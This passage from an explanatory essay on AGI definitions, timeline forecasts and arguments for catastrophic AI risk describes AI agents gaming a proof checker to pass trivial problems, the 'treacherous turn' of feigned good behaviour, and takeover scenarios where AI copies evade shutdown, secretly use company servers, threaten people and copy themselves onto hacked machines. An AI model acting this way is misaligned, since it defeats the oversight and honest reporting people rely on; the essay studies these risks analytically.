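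The third route matters most for the choice of threshold because it doesn't require any machine to exceed human intelligence. If millions of human-level AIs could cooperate well, they might together outperform any group of experts soon after the first one matched a person.

In the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and a commenter disagree about how much progress copies of one researcher would add. Kirk-Giannini imagines duplicating Ava, a talented AI researcher. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less and less talented people. The commenter replies that a few extra Avas would help, but that a company of only Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different people. In the efficiency equation, this is a disagreement about the value of *λ*.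 If *λ* is 1, a hundred Avas make a hundred times as much progress as one, but if it is 0.5, they make ten times as much.

The report also lists seven frictions that could slow progress, each with something that might counter it.

| Friction | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | synthetic data, simulations, learning by interaction |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | income from AI, more efficient systems |
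| Large neural networks are not enough | new methods, perhaps found with the help of AI |
| Research gets harder | more and better AI researchers |
| Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | large groups of AIs, learning from raw data |
| Nobody can measure general superhuman ability | AI that helps to create and run tests |
| Governments or companies slow progress deliberately | economic and military competition |

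Genewein and colleagues think how much any of these matters is an open question. They reply directly to the figures Thorstad uses to show that research is getting harder. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes many years, but a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones after little more than a year of growth in effective compute. That calculation includes growth in spending. Without it, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the same increase takes about two years, whereas human research effort took four decades to grow that much.

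This reply covers only the thinking part of research. Researchers also have to run experiments, and AI experiments use the same scarce computers that run the AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the outcome depends on whether thinking can replace computing power in research. If each is of little use without the other, self-improvement will stall no matter how many AI researchers there are. Even if thinking can replace computing power, the AI still has to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

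The measurement problem may be just as serious, because self-improvement depends on measuring whether each change helped. In one case study cited in the DeepMind report, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. If a similar bug affected the tests in a self-improvement loop, the system's scores could rise steeply without it getting better at anything useful.

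### Evidence from AI doing AI research

AI already contributes to its own development. For example, it has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of working chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well AI plans such research. It tests whether models can choose useful experiments and learn from the results.

The test consisted of eight research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. To separate research judgement from programming skill, the model being tested only described each experiment, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding model under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

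Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a *compute multiplier* of 2.3, meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. This is evidence that better thinking can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, because choosing experiments well gets more out of the same hardware.

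The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Measured against the expert's final score, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because a model can halve the time it takes to equal an expert without getting much further by the end. Reaching known results sooner speeds up research, but to be superintelligent, a machine also has to produce much better results than the experts do.

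Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the tested models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods. The problems may not have required anything more, in which case the test can't show whether AI could make the kind of conceptual breakthrough that might be necessary later.

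The models had one weakness similar to Astra's misreading of its own faulty experiment at Epoch AI. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

Real AI research is also messier than these problems, which all had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could afford many more attempts for the same money.

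The test leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, where they asked models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77%. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgment, since an unpopular proposal might turn out to be the better one. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that models choose problems as well as they choose experiments.

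That assumption affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a model by the AI Futures Project, the chance that improving research judgement alone would set off an accelerating takeoff rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence became about a year and a half earlier. They call this a naive extrapolation. It requires the recent trend to continue, large-scale research to follow the same trend as their small problems, and the skills they didn't test to improve equally fast.

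They also applied their results to an economic model of self-improvement. If AI did all the research, progress would sustain itself under most of the model's plausible settings. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself under only some of those settings, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. On this model, AI could do most of a laboratory's work for years without setting off a rapid takeoff, and the step to superintelligence might become short only when people were no longer needed for the rest.

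## How the choice of threshold changes forecasts

Suppose a forecaster expects machines to match people at nearly all cognitive work in 2029, and to far exceed them after a fixed delay. The second date is 2030 if the delay is one year and 2039 if it is ten. With the ten-year delay, a newspaper that uses "AGI" for machines that match people would report a forecast of AGI in 2029. A newspaper that uses it for machines that far exceed people would report the same forecast as AGI in 2039.

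Two forecasters can also predict AGI for the same year and still disagree about the pace of progress. One might use "AGI" to mean human-level machines, and expect those in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045. The other might use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, and expect human-level machines in 2029 and superintelligence in 2035. Both predict "AGI in 2035", but their forecasts differ by six years for human-level machines and by ten for superintelligence.

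The threshold matters less to people who expect very fast growth. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group that wrote "AI 2027", extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The group didn't know what level of revenue should count as AGI, but revenue would pass $10 trillion only about 20 months before $100 trillion. If revenue grew by 20% a year instead, the same tenfold rise would take more than 12 years.

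### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The definition of HLMI in Bostrom's book comes from a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that they avoided "human-level" because the notion met resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" because people associated it with a particular group. Their definition requires a machine to carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human" and sets no condition on cost. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", since it could mean most professions or the professions that most working people have.

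They then asked people to assume that HLMI existed and to estimate how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years after that, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in the humans it uses for comparison and in how far machines must surpass them, but "most professions" is a much lower bar than "virtually all domains of interest".

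The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | Even odds of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
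| **All** | **170 of 549** | **2040** | **10%** | **75%** |

People who had attended the AGI conferences sent 42% of the replies, which helps to explain why the overall date is 2040 although the other three groups gave dates of 2048 or later. The conference attendees were also more committed than most researchers to general intelligence as the goal of AI.

The groups disagreed more when the threshold was higher. The AGI group and the most-cited researchers were ten years apart on HLMI. The most-cited researchers gave even odds of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, or by roughly 2080. Linear interpolation between the AGI group's two answers gives even odds within about 15 years, or by roughly 2055. Adding medians like this is crude, but the gap grows from 10 years to about 25 because the groups also disagreed about how long it would take to get from HLMI to superintelligence.

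Müller and Bostrom also describe an earlier poll, in which Ben Goertzel and two co-authors asked 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference about three tests. The dates for even odds were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for a Turing test, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Reporting only the school exam date would therefore make the same people look 15 years more optimistic than reporting only the Nobel date.

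### The same term with a higher threshold

Katja Grace has led a series of larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey. It also uses the term HLMI, but for the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers, so machines must exceed human performance rather than match it. A machine that equalled a typical person in 80% of professions would be HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition. It would not qualify under this one, because it could not do every task better than human workers and might not be cheaper.

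AI Impacts, which ran the survey, combined 1,714 answers into a single forecast, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The earlier survey gave 2040, but the 2023 participants were dating a much harder achievement, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious over a decade. The 2022 survey is a better comparison because it used the same definition. It gave 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer in a single year.

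Even with the same definition, forecasts vary with how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half of the participants how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the effect of such framing differences at 10 to 15 years.

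A much larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That is 69 years later than the forecast for every task. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time.

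Sarma and colleagues say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions were about feasibility, and participants were instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some may have ignored this and imagined every employer replacing its staff, which could easily take another 50 years.

Grace and colleagues didn't know what caused the gap, but they mentioned other differences between the questions. Participants considered several specific occupations before answering the question about all occupations, and it may be easier to imagine obstacles to replacing a surgeon than to automating "tasks". Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some participants may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

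The human reference, margin and cost condition were the same in both questions, so the choice between matching and exceeding can't explain the 69-year gap. Many participants probably had no settled forecast for such a remote event and based their answer on whatever the question brought to mind. The 2047 forecast is therefore weak evidence of when machines will meet the definition, although its 13-year change since 2022 is some evidence that researchers' expectations shifted.

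The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling the questions on tasks and occupations and reporting the median expert's forecast. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Depending on the method, the reported chance for almost the same year could therefore be 50% or 20%.

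### A survey from 2026

Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers answered them before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. A newer survey with a precise definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026.

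The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by human performance in 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies most of what other definitions leave open. It's harder to meet than Grace and colleagues' HLMI in one respect, because the machine has to beat very good professionals rather than "human workers". It's easier to meet in others, because it excludes physical work and lets the machine fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a person.

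The panel members estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, which implies an unconditional chance of about 60%. Interpolating between the two dates puts the unconditional chance at 50% in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that a headline saying experts expect AGI by 2050 would put their forecast several years too early.

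The institute's summary also changes the threshold. A footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, whereas the full definition uses the 90th percentile. In a large profession, thousands of people may be above the 90th percentile, so a system could pass that threshold without coming close to the top performer.

The same experts expected that by 2030, twenty years before their median date for AGI, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. This ability is narrower than AGI because the definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, and few occupations consist of separate one-day tasks.

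### Questions that have to be resolved

Unlike people who run opinion surveys, a forecasting platform has to decide whether AGI has arrived, because it scores its users against the outcome. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a continuously updated median, as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* describes. Metaculus has had separate questions on the first "weakly general" AI system and the first general one, both of which depend on a list of tests.

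The weak version required a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. The full version required the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, answer questions in many academic subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and control a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

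Neither list required a system to outperform professionals at their jobs, and neither set a limit on cost. The full version does require physical skill, which the panel's definition excludes. A system that did all the world's office work but couldn't handle small car parts would therefore meet the panel's definition but not Metaculus's. A robot that passed the four Metaculus tests might be unable to work as a lawyer, and so might not meet the panel's definition. Either definition could be met first.

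Tests like these are much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but they may turn out to need less general ability than their designers thought. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on such criteria, including those that require robotics, have fallen from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025. Part of that fall could be because forecasters now think the tests are easier than they looked, rather than because they expect machines to soon be able to do everything people can.

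### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

Some forecasters now give dates only a year away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. It gave separate dates for two milestones and used the term "AGI" for neither.

The first is a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR). An AI company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.

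This definition compares AI with highly skilled humans who have no AI tools. SAR could therefore arrive while human researchers could still speed up the work by helping the AI. The definition also covers only one occupation, so a system could meet it and still be incompetent at law or nursing.

Lifland and colleagues give the second milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They describe it in one place as able to "automate all white-collar work" and in another as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These descriptions could fit quite different machines, since an employer can automate an office job with a system that does it no better than the staff, like the translation agency's Machine C. The name suggests the second meaning, but even that falls short of Bostrom's superintelligence, because any lead over the experts is enough,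 however small.

The main evidence for the new dates comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

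They then tried several ways of estimating when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
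| Keep only runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

The results are close together but not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on data from the same company. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the lower end AI's contribution could not be more than 1.3-fold. The full model gave a later date than February when Lifland and colleagues required it to match an estimate for May as well. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

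The previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), gave forecast dates in August that were only slightly earlier than before. The forecasts then changed between August and November because of new evidence about the speed of progress, not because of the definition of SAR.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AGI are harder to score than forecasts about a fixed measure, partly because people can dispute whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and was one of the forecasters on the LEAP panel, so he was scoring his own predictions as well as other people's.

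| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

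Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

One of the largest forecasting errors was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

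The forecasters misjudged the speed of progress. The meaning of "AGI" doesn't explain these errors, because they knew which test or problem they were predicting. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are also too late, but it isn't conclusive, because companies work hard to improve results on well-known tests and AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in most professional work.

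Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds none. If this pattern continues, AI will meet definitions based on tests of ability earlier than people expect, but it will not meet definitions based on economic change any earlier than expected. The choice of definition would then make an even bigger difference to the date.

### Comparing dates

A date is of little use until the reader has found the tasks, the humans, the margin and the cost condition behind it.

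| Forecast | Tasks | Humans | Lead required | Cost condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | most professions | typical human | none | none | 2040 |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | every task | human workers | any | cheaper than people | 2047 |
| Full automation, Grace and colleagues | every occupation | human workers | any | cheaper than people | 2116 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | 90th-percentile professional | any | up to five times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
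| SAR, Lifland and colleagues | AI research | best researchers, without AI | enough for a company to prefer AI | none stated | 2027 |
| TED-AI, Lifland and colleagues | virtually all | top experts | any | none stated | 35–65% before 2028 |

News coverage often gives only the last column. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who have shortened their forecasts, under a headline that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. One of them, the forecasting group Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The nearest forecast by Lifland and colleagues is for TED-AI, which does not require a large lead over people. A reader who took either "superhuman" or "superintelligent" in Bostrom's sense would need to add the time it takes to go from a small lead to a large one. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which collects similar revisions,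 sensibly includes a section called "Time Until What?".

Different definitions can't explain the biggest disagreement in the table, between the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project. A machine that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks. So TED-AI, in its stricter sense, requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI, and one would expect it to arrive later. But Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

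The panel's definition also requires the system to be on sale, not cost too much, and convince most of the panel. These conditions might add a few years, but probably not more than a decade. The panel answered six months before the November update, without METR's new estimate, and some members would surely give earlier dates now. The rest of the difference between the forecasts is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

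People also disagree when they answer the same question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's earlier surveys, differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. In the reanalysis of the 2023 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less, although the median was 20%. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

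Individual experts are also very unsure of their own dates. Under the panel's precise definition, and assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median answers give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. The middle half of the probability therefore spans 26 years, far more than the ten-year delay between the two imaginary headlines.

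## Whether catastrophic risk requires superintelligence

Some proposed rules for AI would apply only to superintelligence, because their supporters think it could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. If a less capable machine could do the same, those rules would take effect too late. Of the four main arguments for expecting such a catastrophe, only Bostrom's requires a machine that meets his definition of superintelligence.

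### Bostrom's argument

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence well ahead of its rivals could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough technological and other superiority to control the world.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
3. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence would probably find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources.
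4. Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence goals that people could safely live with.
5. So the first superintelligence might well take control of the world and destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom calls the claim about intelligence and goals the *orthogonality thesis*. A chess program illustrates it on a small scale. The program looks many moves ahead, scores each position, and picks the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. The thesis implies only that a superintelligence *could* have harmful goals, not that it probably would.

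*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals call for similar means. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire computers and resist shutdown, because it could calculate more digits with more computers and none if someone switched it off. It would have this reason without any ill will towards people. If the machine had only ordinary human abilities, people could probably stop it, so Bostrom's argument depends on the machine being superintelligent.

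One objection is that a machine can gain a decisive advantage only if it is far ahead of the others. If the step from human level to superintelligence takes years, several companies will probably have similar machines, which could hold each other back. But that wouldn't necessarily protect people. European empires were rivals, and they divided Africa among themselves without asking the people who lived there. This reply assumes that no powerful machine would be on humanity's side, so it depends on the claim about goals.

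That claim is harder to assess than it was in 2014. Developers now train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the models' goals are not chosen at random from all possible goals. Bostrom's answer is the *treacherous turn*. A machine with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals. This argument is reasonable for machines that understand their situation and can plan, but it is no reason to think that any particular machine is pretending.

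Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give a more confident version of the argument on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They also think human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly, and give the example of the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

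If general ability developed the way ability at Go did, the catastrophe would still require a superintelligence, but the last good chance to prevent it would come at about human level. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a machine can practise by playing itself millions of times, with a clear result each time, which it can't do for a task like running a government.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

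Karnofsky thinks that machines no cleverer than people could be enough. He argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes:

1. Someone will build an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. The computing power needed to train it will be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies for a year.
3. The copies could earn money, acquire more computers and do research, until their numbers and resources rivalled humanity's.
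4. If they worked together against people, they could probably find a way to prevent a shutdown.
5. So human-level AI could defeat humanity if it had that aim.

He leaves aside whether AI would have that aim. In his view, a technology that could end civilisation if it "tried" is worrying enough while that question is open.

For the argument to hold, each copy only has to match people who are well above average. Karnofsky suggests the copies might have skills comparable to those of scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. A machine that only matched the median adult would be much less dangerous, since the median adult can't break into a well-protected computer network.

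He bases his numbers on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations, and that one copy then uses 10^14 operations per second:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

The owner could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. A copy that never rests works 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person working full-time, so the copies would do the work of about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

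The result is very sensitive to both assumptions.

| Operations to train | Operations per second for each copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^26 | 10^14 | 32,000 |
| 10^26 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 million |

The second row uses Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, which is about ten times Karnofsky's. In the last two rows, training takes 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's frontier AI law applies. If developers reach human level with a training run that small, Karnofsky's estimate allows only 32,000 copies, which is fewer than the number of employees at a large technology company.

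But Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy is probably too high for a language model. A language model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. One with 100 billion active parameters that writes ten tokens a second uses 2 × 10^12 operations per second, a fiftieth of Karnofsky's figure. At that rate, the owner could run 1.6 million copies. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the number would reach 160 million in two years. So Karnofsky's army of copies is plausible, but it might take a few years to assemble rather than being available from the start.

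Even 300 million copies might not amount to a collective superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short of one, and these copies would do only as much work as adding about a quarter to the world's working-age population. Karnofsky's argument therefore differs from Bostrom's in more than spreading the intelligence over many machines.

Karnofsky thinks the AIs could get around people switching off servers, though he agrees that this would make things harder for them. They might pay or threaten people to rent computers for them, or use a company's servers for their own plans while appearing to do their normal work. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too, and people still start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

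The comparison with revolutions leaves out that an AI company can record everything its models write to one another, which no government can do with its citizens. A conspiracy of millions of copies should therefore be much easier to detect than a human one, as long as the company's monitoring works and the copies don't control it.

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group of machines could win. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power protects people only if some of the AIs stay on the side of humans. If most of them would rather cooperate with each other, the outcome depends on the total number of AIs and their resources, compared with those of people.

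Limiting the number of copies might not remove the danger either. If the world had plenty of computers but very few human-level AIs, a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself onto them, earn money and rent more. It would need to be very good at hacking and avoiding detection, but not at everything.

### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this kind of selective ability central to his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

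- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power to whoever does them well, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model represents reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

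Carlsmith breaks his argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that sometimes do but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% |
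| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He requires AI with higher performance than Karnofsky does, but less generality. A system could outperform every human hacker, propagandist and strategist and still be very bad at accounting or at teaching a child to read. It would meet Carlsmith's first condition but fail nearly every definition of AGI.

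This makes his argument especially relevant to machines with uneven abilities. A system that was superhuman at a few dangerous tasks could easily fall short of a threshold based on its average score or on "most tasks". Computers have long been far better than the best people at chess, which confers little power by itself, but other superhuman abilities may be more dangerous.

A plan to gain power takes many steps, however, and a system with serious weaknesses will probably fail at one of them. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this protects people for now against a sudden takeover. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, a system that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the plan only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the plan 82% of the time.

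Companies are trying hard to remove this protection because customers want reliable AI. A system that can retry a failed step without anyone noticing also needs much less reliability than the calculation implies. Skorburg agrees that the reliability gap won't last forever. He worries less about a rebellion than about what people will do to close the gap, because most ways of making AI reliable involve rebuilding human work around the AI.

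### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues also think that people could lose control without a rebellion. Their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues along these lines:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
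3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, even if their leaders would prefer not to.
4. As institutions need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to object.
5. So humanity could permanently lose influence over its future, even if no AI ever tries to take control.

This can happen without any machine outperforming people, because a low enough price is also a reason to switch, as in the example of the translation agency. But the argument depends on machines that can do a great many kinds of work, including policing and soldiering. Carlsmith's argument is almost the reverse, since it depends on exceptional performance at a few tasks.

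Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to some states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments don't need to tax citizens' work, so they can ignore them. Norway is a counterexample, since it has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy. Pensioners are another, because politicians compete for their votes even though most of them neither work nor fight.

These cases show that strong institutions can protect people whose work nobody needs. But Norway was a stable democracy before it began producing oil in 1971, and it still relies on its citizens for almost everything else. Pensioners live among younger workers who expect to retire. Nobody has seen whether voting and property rights would survive for long if governments and companies needed hardly anyone.

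The word "permanently" is the hardest part of the argument to defend. If the process takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption suggests, voters will have many chances to elect governments that tax AI companies or share out their profits. Kulveit and colleagues' point about competition casts doubt on whether this would be enough, because a country that restrained its own AI might fall behind one that didn't. International agreements could reduce that pressure, but they are hard to make and enforce.

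### Misuse of narrow systems

People could also do enormous harm with an AI that has no goals of its own and can do only one thing. Urbina and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their company's software designed new drugs and normally rejected toxic molecules. As an experiment, they made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

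Someone with a list of molecules would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the chemical and spread it. But the AI might give a group that could do the rest the one thing it lacked. A nerve agent kills only the people it reaches, whereas an engineered disease could spread around the world.

Bostrom now expects serious dangers before AGI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the examples of specialised systems that help more people make bioweapons, control swarms of drones, or destabilise politics enough to start a major war. None of these systems would have to match a person in every area, so the arrival of AGI is a poor signal for when to start guarding against them.

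### Limited ability as the main safeguard

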